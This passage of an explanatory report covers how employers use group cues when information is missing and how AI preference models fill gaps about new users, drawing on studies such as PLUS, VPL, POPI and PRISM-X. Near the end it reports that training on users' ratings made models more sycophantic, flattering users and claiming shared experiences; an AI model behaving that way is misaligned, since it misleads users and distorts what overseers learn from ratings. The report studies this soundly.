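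At employers that had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and over 40 percent more after it. Black men without a record could no longer show that they had none, and employers' assumption that white men had no record benefited those who did.

The employers seem to have relied on a racial stereotype and ignored a better predictor of a criminal record on the same form. Some of the fictitious men had a GED, a certificate for people who left high school without a diploma. According to J-PAL, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet applicants with one got callbacks as often as those with a diploma.

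Changes in callbacks don't necessarily translate into changes in employment, and studies disagree about the policy's effect on employment. In *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen compared places that adopted the policy at different times and found that it lowered the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled black men and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. By contrast, Shoag and Veuger found that the policy helped low-skilled African-American workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have a conviction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination*.

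Agan and Starr's result is compatible with either finding. In *“Ban the Box” Helps Ex-Cons Find Work, but May Hurt Prospects for Law-Abiding Blacks* (2016), Starr told Mother Jones that the net effect on black employment depends on how many black applicants have records, because applicants with records got more callbacks once the box was removed. Agan and Starr assigned the names and records at random, so their experiment provides stronger evidence about how employers use a name when they can't see a record. It can't show how many people end up in work, especially as employers may still check records before making a final offer.

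Studies of the opposite change, in which employers received more information about applicants, support the same mechanism. Doleac and Hansen cite such studies in a research brief, with examples including criminal records, drug tests and credit histories. This information is less favourable on average for black job-seekers, yet giving it to employers helped black men and women find work, presumably because applicants with good results could now show them.

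An assistant could repeat the employers' mistake if a privacy rule removed the wrong information. If Nell's assistant deletes what she said about her ten years of Python but can still see her first name, it loses the evidence that set her apart and is left with a cue to her group. Hiding the group as well might prevent this. In the experiment with the dots, participants who never learned the colour treated the two groups alike, though they were less accurate. The employers probably also reacted strongly partly because a bad hire is expensive, which makes it tempting to reject any applicant they have doubts about. An assistant that guesses wrong about Nell's experience, however, can correct itself in the next message.

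### How can a belief make itself true?

In Arrow's theory, how people are judged changes their qualities, which were fixed in the studies described so far. Fang and Moro explain how this happens. Employers can see a worker's group for free but must pay to find out whether the worker has the skills for a job. They start with a belief about how common those skills are in each group.

Suppose a skilled worker is worth $100 a day and checking a candidate costs the equivalent of $10 a day. If 80 percent of a group have the skills, employers spend $12.50 on checks for every skilled worker they find, and competition brings the wage to $87.50. If only 40 percent of another group have them, employers spend $25 per skilled worker and the wage is $75. The lower wage gives people in that group less reason to train, which can make the 40 percent figure correct even if both groups began with the same abilities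 and training costs.

Coate and Loury (1993) kept wages fixed and let employers choose how strict to be. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how two opposite beliefs can both be right. A skilled job pays $10,000 more than an unskilled one. Training for it costs each worker between nothing and $10,000, with the costs spread evenly over that range. Employers can't see who has trained, so they give a test. Trained workers pass 20 percent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 30 percent of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains as much from hiring a trained worker as it loses from hiring an untrained one, so it will hire anyone who is more likely than not to have trained.

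If employers believe that 70 percent of a group have trained:

1. Someone with an unclear result has an 86 percent chance of being trained, so employers hire both the clear passes and the unclear results.
2. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 30 to 100 percent, which is worth $7,000.
3. Everyone whose training costs less than $7,000 trains. That is 70 percent of the group, as employers believed.

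If employers believe that 20 percent have trained:

1. Someone with an unclear result has only a 40 percent chance of being trained, so employers hire only the clear passes.
2. Training raises a worker's chance from zero to 20 percent, which is worth $2,000.
3. Only 20 percent of the group train, and employers are right again.

These employers' beliefs are accurate in both cases. No single worker in the second group can escape the employers' low expectations by training, because four times out of five the result will be unclear and the employer will assume the worker is untrained. Yet if the whole group trained at the higher rate and employers expected it, workers and employers would both be better off.

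Such traps don't always exist. Whether they do depends on how training costs vary among workers and on what the test reveals. Workers also have no incentive to train if employers hire everyone regardless of the result. Fang and Moro add that these theories mostly explain why inequality lasts rather than how it began. In theory, a belief could sustain itself this way, but none of the wage, rental or criminal-record studies tests whether this happened.

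For an assistant's users, the nearest thing to training is the effort of writing a precise question or correcting a wrong assumption. If Nell gets a beginner's answer however she phrases her question, she has less reason to describe her Python error in technical detail, and her shorter messages then look like a beginner's. For this to happen widely, many users would have to notice the pattern and give up, rather than tell the assistant what they want or switch to another one. Software seems more likely to confirm its own assumptions by learning from its record of giving women simple answers, because that doesn't require users to change their behaviour.

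## How do preference models fill in what they do not know about a user?

A preference model can use people's past choices to shape an assistant's later answers. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one each person picks, and train the model to predict those picks. They then use the model's scores to train the assistant or to choose among several drafts. When a user has compared few responses or none, the model has to predict their preferences mostly from other people's choices, and designs differ in whose choices they use.

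### One reward for everyone

Most preference models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a score, called its reward and written r. The chance that a user prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

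This formula does not include the user. As a result, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, the fitted probability for each response is the share of people who picked it when many people have compared the same two responses. They call this majority voting.

Suppose 70 percent of users pick a plain answer to a Python question nine times out of ten, while the other 30 percent, including Nell, pick it one time in ten. Overall, users pick the plain answer 66 percent of the time, so the model predicts 66 percent for everybody. This prediction is 24 points too low for the majority and 56 points too high for Nell's group. If the majority grows to 80 percent of users, the errors become 16 and 64 points. Li and colleagues prove that the shared prediction is always further from the smaller group's preference, and that the distance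 grows with the size of the majority.

Using the scores makes the outcome even more lopsided. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer would give everyone the plain one. Training the assistant on the scores can have nearly the same effect, depending on the KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model close to its starting version. In the standard solution, training multiplies the odds of the plain answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the plain answer's lead in reward and β the strength of the penalty. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, after training it will give the plain one 66 percent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

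An even split in users' preferences causes a different problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The model gives the two responses about equal rewards, so it helps neither user.

### Adding a description of the user

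The usual remedy is to give the reward model a second input, z, that describes the user:

P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(A|z) − r(B|z))

Here r(A|z) is the reward of response A for a user with description z. Two users with different descriptions can now get opposite predictions for the same pair of responses. The simplest z is an account number, but that works only for people whose choices were in the training data. For anyone else, the system has to derive z from something the person has said or done.

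Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use text for z. Their method, PLUS, trains two language models together. A summarizer writes a short user profile from past conversations, and a reward model reads the profile and predicts what the user will choose. One round of training goes like this:

1. The summarizer reads a few examples from a user's history, each with the user's message, the response the user chose and the one they rejected.
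2. It writes z, a summary of the user's preferences. For real users, the instructions set a limit of 100 words and ask for general preferences rather than the topics of particular conversations.
3. The reward model reads z followed by another of the user's messages, and scores the two responses to it.
4. The summarizer receives the reward log σ(r(A|z) − r(B|z)), where A is the response that the user in fact chose. Reinforcement learning makes summaries that earn a high reward more likely.
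5. The reward model then trains on the summaries, so that it gives the chosen responses a higher probability. The next round starts with both models slightly changed.

The summarizer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice, so it is at most zero. It is −0.11 if that probability was 90 percent, −0.69 if it was 50 percent and −2.30 if it was 10 percent. If Nell picked the technical answer and her profile reads "She wants simple explanations", the summarizer might get a reward near −2.30, and training would make such a profile less likely for users with a history like hers. But the reward depends only on the prediction, so a profile based on a stereotype gets the same reward as one based on evidence if it predicts equally well.

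An untrained summarizer may describe traits that don't help predict a user's choices. In an artificial dataset called Pets, half the users prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summarizer described one user as liking short, factual information, which doesn't indicate whether they prefer to talk about cats. The trained summarizer identified a user as interested in cats. With trained summaries, the reward model correctly predicted 99.8 percent of choices, while a single reward model shared by all users did no better than guessing.

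In a harder dataset, where each artificial user values either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS scored 69.4 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for a shared reward model. PLUS did as well as a reward model to which Nam and colleagues gave each user's type. But the summarizer only has to work out which of two types each user belongs to.

### Known users and new users

Real people are harder to predict. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and about 20 language models, in which participants rated competing responses. Nam and colleagues trained models on data from 1,000 of these people, then tested whether the models could predict the same people's choices in a held-out conversation, and the choices of 308 new people given a few of those people's past conversations.

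| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| One reward for everyone, plus an estimate of how much people disagree | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Hidden vector for each user (VPL) | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Summaries from an untrained summarizer | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Users' own ratings of what matters to them | 62.6 | 62.3 |

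PLUS scores highest for known users, but it leads a shared reward by only 3.1 points. The test contained about 1,000 comparisons, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 3 points either way. For new users, the two models that can't personalize do best, and PLUS scores lower than even its own untrained version.

Nam and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that ignores individual differences still predicts most people's preferences correctly. They think the personalized models failed because they had too little data for such varied users. The models may also be giving too much weight to a few noisy conversations.

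*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), by Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, found a similar result after filtering PRISM down to messages on which personal taste ought to matter. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a shared reward still predicted 64.3 percent of choices, while three earlier personalized designs predicted between 54 and 58 percent. The shared reward had the advantage that it could also learn from all the data that the filter removed. But adding written descriptions of the users to it didn't improve its accuracy either (63.1 percent).

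PLUS has a more impressive result for new users, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was given the summaries before answering and its answers beat its ordinary ones 72 percent of the time. The judge was a reward model that had been given each person's ratings of what matters to them, and the last row of the table suggests that such a model predicts only about 62 percent of new users' real choices. When Nam and colleagues asked GPT models to predict new users' real choices directly, the summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9 to 72.1 percent, but the newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.35 percent with or without them.

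A profile can make a reward model less accurate even when everything in it is true. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on questions that came with a record of the same person's earlier questions. Each question had two responses of similar general quality, one generated to satisfy that person's criteria and one to avoid them. Adding the earlier questions to the input lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. These models had never been trained on such records, and working out what someone wants now from what they asked before takes some inference.

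Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of criteria for the current question. Training a reward model for the task had mixed results. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best standard model in this test, picked the right response 72 to 76 percent of the time with no information about the user, and 98 to 99 percent of the time when given the user's actual criteria. Ma and colleagues attribute the first result to overlap between what the user wants and what nearly everyone wants. A model that relies on general preferences therefore gets about halfway from guessing to near-perfect prediction, which is a high baseline for a user profile to beat.

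### Falling back on other people's choices

When evidence about a user runs short, one option is to fall back on the general preference. P-DPO, a method that Li and colleagues propose, does this. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model. P-DPO adds a vector, or list of numbers, for each user, which is the sum of a generic vector that everyone shares and a personal offset. Training uses each choice both with the user's identity and with the identity hidden, which trains the generic vector to work for unknown users. A new user gets only the generic vector.

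Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. They took summaries of Reddit posts that ten workers had compared, and changed the recorded choices so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the system wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. For an unknown user, its summaries were about as long as those of a system trained without personalization. A new user who prefers short summaries would get the long ones the majority prefers, even though the system had learned to shorten summaries for users with that preference.

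This fallback is an average over everyone whose choices were used in training, without dividing them into groups. Those people may differ from the people who use the product.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which also describes each user with a vector, z, but infers it from a few of the user's choices, so it can handle someone new. One network takes the choices as input and produces a range of plausible values for z, and the reward model uses values from that range. During training, a penalty grows as the range departs from a prior, which is the spread of values the system starts with before it has any data on the user. The effect is much like shrinkage towards the prior.

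Without any choices from a user, VPL has only the prior, and averaging its predictions over the prior gives roughly the population average. Sometimes VPL fails to personalize even when it has a user's choices. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that when data are sparse and the reward model is very flexible, the reward model can learn to ignore z and assign the same reward for every user.

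When VPL works as intended, the first few choices can replace the population average with something closer to a group average. A simplified version with two types of user and invented numbers shows how:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| Chance of picking step-by-step knitting instructions | 80 percent | 30 percent |
| Chance of picking a plain answer about Python | 90 percent | 20 percent |

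Before Nell has chosen anything, the system gives her a 62 percent chance of picking the plain Python answer (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). When she picks step-by-step knitting instructions, the probability that she belongs to type 1 rises from 60 to 80 percent. Her predicted chance of picking the plain Python answer rises to 76 percent, although she has revealed nothing about Python. If most people of type 1 are women, the system has come close to inferring "woman, therefore simple explanations" without any field for gender. Her later choices can correct this error. If she then picks a technical answer about Python, the chance that she will want a plain one next time drops to 43 percent.

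Other designs build the types into the model. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a weighted mix of a few prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from everyone's choices. A newcomer can start with the average of all users seen so far. Once the newcomer has made some choices, the system adjusts their weights but not the prototypes, so it can describe Nell only as a blend of patterns common among other people. Chen, Rege and colleagues expect subgroups to share preferences "owing to demographics", education or culture. If they are right, a prototype could end up close to the average of a demographic group even though nobody named that group.

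In one version of P-DPO, each user's vector is a mix of cluster centres. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses an algorithm to sort descriptions of users' preferences into clusters. It then trains the cluster centres further and uses them to fill in what the system doesn't know about new users who have given little feedback.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that explicitly relies on other people's data but is designed to reduce that reliance. The system learns from complete profiles how common each preference is and which preferences tend to go together. It then chooses a limited number of questions for the new user and revises its estimates after each answer. If Nell said early on that she wants technical detail, the system would combine her answer with correlations among other people to estimate the preferences it hadn't asked about.

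### Falling back on a language model's associations

PLUS and other systems that write user profiles can also draw on associations that a language model learned in training. A summarizer can always write a fluent profile from three conversations, even when they contain too little evidence to support it.

Some of these paragraphs are so vague that they effectively describe the average user. One PLUS summary for a new PRISM user begins "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which would suit almost anyone. Ryan and colleagues measured something similar with their own method, SynthesizeMe, by asking GPT-4o mini whether the description of a user strongly matched what that user had said they wanted from a language model. With the largest model they tried, 56 percent of descriptions did, but so did 46 to 47 percent of descriptions paired with a random user. Most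 of the matches would apparently have occurred even with another user's description.

A more specific profile can be worse if the details come from the language model and not from the user. SynthesizeMe works with roughly 5 to 15 comparisons between responses per person. A language model first suggests why the user might have preferred one response to the other. Ryan and colleagues call these explanations speculation at this stage. The system discards explanations that lead to the wrong prediction, keeps the set that best predicts comparisons it had held back, and uses that set to write a description of the user.

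Checking guesses against further choices is a sensible safeguard, but a weak one when there are so few choices to check against. Suppose the system sets aside four comparisons and tries ten independent sets of explanations, each no better than coin flips. There is almost an even chance that at least one set predicts all four comparisons correctly. An explanation that started as a stereotype could also pass this check by chance, and it is more likely to pass than a coin-flip explanation if the stereotype is partly true.

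Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a summarizer by reinforcement learning, much as PLUS does, but reward it for helping an assistant to favour the response that the user preferred. They show that the quantity the training minimizes has this structure:

loss = assistant's prediction error + constant − information the summary adds about the user's choice beyond the prompt

Because of the last term, a summary gets no credit for repeating what the user's message already shows. If Nell pastes in a Python error, "writes Python" adds little. "Is a woman" would add something if women and men in the training data chose differently, because the formula gives credit for information beyond the prompt, even if that information is only a group average.

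POPI's summaries are also short. On a dataset of scientific explanations for readers at five educational levels, training cut them from about 536 tokens (words or parts of words) to 53. The summary for a user who was meant to be a child specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", and the one for an expert specified technical accuracy and jargon. Such a label works when every user in the data has one of five levels, but it would suit Nell badly, since she may want technical detail about Python and a gentle introduction to something else.

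A system that receives demographic details can come to depend on them heavily. AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, lets researchers supply different kinds of information about a user. The full version of POPI predicted 90 percent of choices from demographic details, but only 53 percent from the user's past choices and 54 percent from things the user had written. Demographic details are highly informative in AlignX but may be much less so elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that the summaries they inspected were mostly about style and topics, but acknowledge that nothing in the training objective keeps personal attributes out.

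| Design | Fallback with no evidence about the user | Can it become a group average if no one supplies a demographic field? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | Population average | No |
| P-DPO | Generic vector, a population average | Not in the basic version, but possible in the version with clusters |
| VPL | Prior, roughly a population average | Yes, after the first few choices |
| PAL | Average of the users seen so far | Yes, as weight moves to particular prototypes |
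| PLUS, POPI, SynthesizeMe | Language model's own associations | Yes, from the first conversation |

Text has one clear advantage over vectors because Nell can read it. She would spot "wants simple explanations" and could delete it, but a weight of 0.8 on the second prototype would mean nothing to her.

Developers can also tell the language model what to leave out. For *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues gave language models two responses and had them describe a user who would prefer one over the other. To limit stereotyping, they told the models to infer broad traits, such as interests, personality or information needs, and to avoid protected attributes such as race. Like Claude's default rule on sensitive matters, this instruction may keep labels out of the text without keeping out the preferences that a model infers from them.

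The format of the descriptions also encourages guessing. Each one has to say, from a single choice, that the user *is* something and therefore prefers something. As Balepur and colleagues point out, a person who prefers the suggestion "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may want vegetarian food, enthusiasm or just a short answer. Their best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote descriptions that fitted the choice 91 percent of the time, according to GPT-4o. That was good enough for creating varied examples to train an assistant to follow the preferences people state. But all three explanations of the pizza choice would pass the same test, so passing it is not enough for a profile of a real person, which has to give the true explanation.

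## Does knowing a user's group help predict what that user wants?

Group data should help an assistant most when it has little or no data about the individual user. Even then, much of the information it needs applies to nearly everyone, and details such as age and gender often add little.

### Guessing a new user's choices

A language model's general knowledge can be a useful substitute for missing data. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used it to predict choices such as which train a traveller will take, before seeing that traveller choose anything. The language model first states the person's likely trade-offs in ordinary units. If it guesses that a Swiss traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, each minute counts for half a franc, and a train that takes 40 minutes longer has to be 20 francs cheaper to be equally attractive. The system turns these guesses into a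 score for each option, and then into probabilities, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows more than two options:

P(user picks option j) = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over all the options)

The guesses serve as the system's prior, and it revises them after each choice the user makes.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 users from each. Before a user's first choice, it predicted 5 to 40 percentage points more choices correctly than an uninformed prior, which doesn't even assume that people dislike high prices. (The uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on two datasets, including the one with the 40-point gain, so the top of that range is slightly flattering.)

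The table shows the percentage of first choices predicted correctly. The last column is for a different model, which was fitted to other people's real choices in the same survey. It shows how much that model's accuracy changed when it also received the user's personal details.

| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with personal details | Effect of personal details on the survey-based model |
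|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | +7.2 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | +1.8 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | −0.4 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | +0.2 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | +0.1 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | +0.4 |

On most datasets, most of the gain came from knowing about the task. Personal details clearly helped the language model on the first three datasets, made no clear difference on the next three, and lowered its accuracy by 3 points for credit cards.

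Many of the details that helped were much more closely related to the choice than age or gender. For London trips, they included whether the household owned a car and whether the traveller had a free travel pass. For beer, they included how often the person bought it and what they usually paid. These facts are mostly evidence about the individual, so we can't tell from the gains how much a group average helps. The only personal details in the credit-card data were age, gender and income, and the language model did better without them. That test was awkward, though, because some card features appear in the published data only under labels such as "reward program 2", so the model had to guess how a customer would feel about them without knowing what they were.

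Age, gender and income apparently don't help much in predicting which credit card someone wants. The survey-based model learned from hundreds of real customers how card preferences vary with these details, but they raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points. Stereotypes in the language model therefore can't be the only reason personal details added so little.

The language model's advantage also shrinks quickly. On three datasets, the uninformed prior matched its accuracy after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues estimate that surveying between 6 and 40 people would let a company match the language model's prior on a measure that accounts for both accuracy and how confident each prediction was. To match accuracy alone, about six people or fewer would be enough on every dataset except beer.

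Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, tested how much demographic details improve predictions about a person when other evidence is available and when it isn't. They had a language model write profiles of 480 respondents from their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects. The model then filled in the survey again as each person. Removing demographic details lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 90.5 percent when the profile covered a question's topic, and from 57.4 to 54.8 percent when it didn't. The details helped more when the profile left out the topic, but the gain was still a modest 2.6 points.

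### Adding a demographic profile

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, used the same survey to test whether demographic profiles help a model predict individuals or only make its answers more typical of their groups. They had seven language models answer 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics, for 1,000 respondents, with and without a profile. The profile gave the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

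Accuracy here is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and each person's own, averaged over all respondents. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Their main measure of stereotyping, the homogenization rate, works as follows:

1. For each group, such as people with the same level of education, find the median human answer to every question. Together these medians form the group's centre.
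2. Measure the distance from the centre to a person's real answers, across all the questions at once.
3. Measure the distance from the centre to the answers the model gave for that person.
4. Count the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre than their own are, and average the result over the six attributes.

A model could score highly by giving everyone moderate answers, whatever their group. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the real rate exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled rates, the model's answers track each person's own group, in addition to any middle ground the groups share.

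| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Homogenization rate, percent | Attributes that passed the permutation test | Gap between groups, relative to real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0 | 1 of 6 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3 | 6 of 6 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4 | 3 of 6 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9 | 6 of 6 | 1.77 |
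| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8 | 6 of 6 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8 | 6 of 6 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2 | 6 of 6 | 1.46 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but the models that were least accurate without profiles gained the most. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.599 when it gave everybody the same answers, and the best score any model achieved with a profile was 0.617. Part of the gain may also come simply from answering on behalf of a person, because one instruction asked the model for its own general perspective and the other told it to tailor its answer to a user. Giving the model a stranger's profile would separate this effect from the effect of the profile's content.

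### Is a high homogenization rate a mistake?

Zhong and colleagues compare the models with a human baseline of about 50 percent and treat anything higher as excess. The baseline is how often one group member's answers are closer to the centre than another's, which must be about half the time when both people are picked at random from the same group. A model could match this baseline by copying the answers of a random member of the user's group, but its average squared error would be twice that of predicting the group mean.

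An accurate model should score well above 50 percent, because shrinkage also moves estimates towards the group average. For 75 percent of users in the earlier example of technical detail, the best possible estimate after one interaction is closer to the group mean than the user's true value is. After sixteen interactions, this falls to 58 percent. With no evidence about the individual, the best estimate is the group mean, so the rate is 100 percent. Combining many questions also raises the rate, because an estimate is unlikely to be further from the group mean than the user's true values are across all the questions together.

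The models in this experiment were given only six demographic facts about each person. They could reproduce someone's individual opinions only by luck, so a rate of 80 percent doesn't show that they ignored evidence about the user. The permutation test doesn't show this either, because a model that used correct group averages sensibly would pass it.

Qwen2.5-7B is a better example of stereotyping. The profile made its predictions less accurate, and for 69 percent of users its answers were closer to the group centre than the user's own answers were. Correct group averages, properly used, shouldn't lower accuracy. But only three of the six attributes passed the permutation test for this model, so the pattern may partly reflect a general tendency towards middling answers.

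The last column of the table is probably the clearest evidence of error. If a model's estimates are right on average for each group, its estimated gaps between groups should match the real gaps. Four models exaggerated those gaps by between 40 and 77 percent. People made a similar mistake in Esponda and colleagues' experiment with orange and green groups, even though they knew the true averages. GPT-5.1 moved 81 percent of users towards the centre, but it slightly understated the gaps and gained accuracy, which looks more like a sensible use of limited information.

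Zhong and colleagues also tested the models with conversations instead of profiles. A language model played each respondent and asked for career or investment advice while mentioning the same demographic facts. The average homogenization rate fell from 66 to 44 percent, and they conclude that dialogue partly reverses stereotyping. But GPT-5.1 did not get better at predicting individual respondents. Its homogenization rate fell from 81 to 32 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.613 to 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both lower than with no information about the user.

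The same thing could have happened in their check on 80 real conversations. Three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group centres than they had with profiles, but that doesn't show whether the answers fitted the user better. In a further small test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 true statements about each respondent's values, such as "this user strongly values family", alongside the profile. Its homogenization rate rose from 81 to 93 percent. They suspect that the statements acted as further clues to the person's group. This is a concern for systems that store notes about users, though without an accuracy figure it is hard to tell whether the statements made the predictions worse.

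### Predicting which response someone will prefer

Opinions on religion and politics are quite different from what Nell wants in an explanation of a Python error. The PRISM dataset is closer because it records people's ratings of language models' responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 29,347 of its ratings, from 1,396 people, to test what personal information adds when predicting which of two responses someone will rate higher.

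A simple model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. Adding demographic details and people's experience with language models lowered this by 0.55 percentage points. More information can't make an ideal estimate worse, but a real system has to learn from limited data how each group's tastes differ, and its mistakes can outweigh the benefit of the information. The most useful personal information, taken from people's written feedback in other conversations, added only 0.13 points, while a better model of what people like in general added 1.11.

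People have lasting differences in taste. Participants gave higher ratings to longer responses on average, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the strength of this preference varied a good deal. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17, so someone one standard deviation below the average would barely reward length. It is difficult to identify who those people are. Most participants had about six conversations, and weights calculated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with weights from the other half. A system that tried to learn one user's tastes from so few ratings would mostly be fitting noise.

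Nell's own words might be more useful. People who asked for shorter responses in their feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. How much they said they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety relative to one another had no detectable relationship to the weight they gave length. An assistant would probably learn more by asking her whether she wants longer or shorter explanations than by asking how much she values helpfulness.

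### Testing personalized models on the people they were made for

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 PRISM participants in 52 countries, about two years after they had given their original ratings. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' preferences together
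- the same model after training with P-DPO, which also learns a vector for each user
- a prompted model, which read either the person's demographic details or those details plus a written summary of their preferences.

| Model | Picked as best after the first response, percent | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model | Average length of first response, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
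| Individual training | 31.8 | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled training | 28.5 | +4.3 | 355 |
| Unmodified | 22.0 | | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.6 | 262 |

Most of the improvement came from training on what people in general had preferred. Adjusting to the individual raised ratings by another 1.5 points, and participants would have paid only about 10 cents a week more for it. This comparison may understate what personalization can do, because the pooled model could also adapt a little. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different tastes may ask about different things, so a model can learn which style of answer goes with which kind of question. That would help users whose tastes match those of others who ask about the same topic. Nell, for example, could get the answers that most people who ask about knitting like.

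The model prompted with only demographic details did worse than one given no information about the user. Its average rating was 52, compared with 59 when the prompt also included a summary of the person's preferences, and 65 for individual training. Length is a simpler explanation for the poor result than bad guesses based on demographics. The prompted models gave the shortest responses, and each additional 100 characters in a first response raised its odds of being picked by 57 percent. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the prompted model was no longer clearly less likely to be picked than the unmodified one. They also used small models and didn't optimize the prompts, so a stronger assistant might make better use of the same details.

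Higher ratings don't necessarily mean that a model serves its users better. When another language model scored the conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, both kinds of training had increased it by half a point on a ten-point scale. The trained models also behaved more like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. People rewarded both traits, even after allowing for length, though they rewarded specific answers more. Sycophancy also built up over a conversation. When either the model or the user was more flattering, the other tended to be more flattering in the next turn. A system that learns from such ratings could become more agreeable while seeming to understand its users better.

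Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. It then held its own conversations and ranked the four models. Its overall ranking matched people's, but it picked the individual's favourite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Reading the person's real conversations raised this to 40 percent. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the simulation.

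Some of GPT-4o's failures were unrelated to groups. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in first position best 45 percent of the time and the model in last position best 7 percent of the time. Other failures look more like stereotyping, because the simulated users repeated their demographic details far more than real people did and their conversations were much more alike than real people's. A description that is good enough to predict a population's preferences can still be unreliable for predicting what one member wants.

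Participants preferred to be asked what they want. They rated ways of personalizing an AI from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and the control they allowed. Methods that rely on people's stated preferences or their ratings of responses averaged 74, while methods that need no such input averaged 53. The second group included demographic details, chat history, psychological traits and camera recordings of facial expressions. The last two were the least popular, so the average probably understates how highly people rated the use of demographic details.

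A user's stated preferences can also stay useful for years. When participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still represented their preferences, although nearly half edited it when they had the chance.

### When the user asks for personalization

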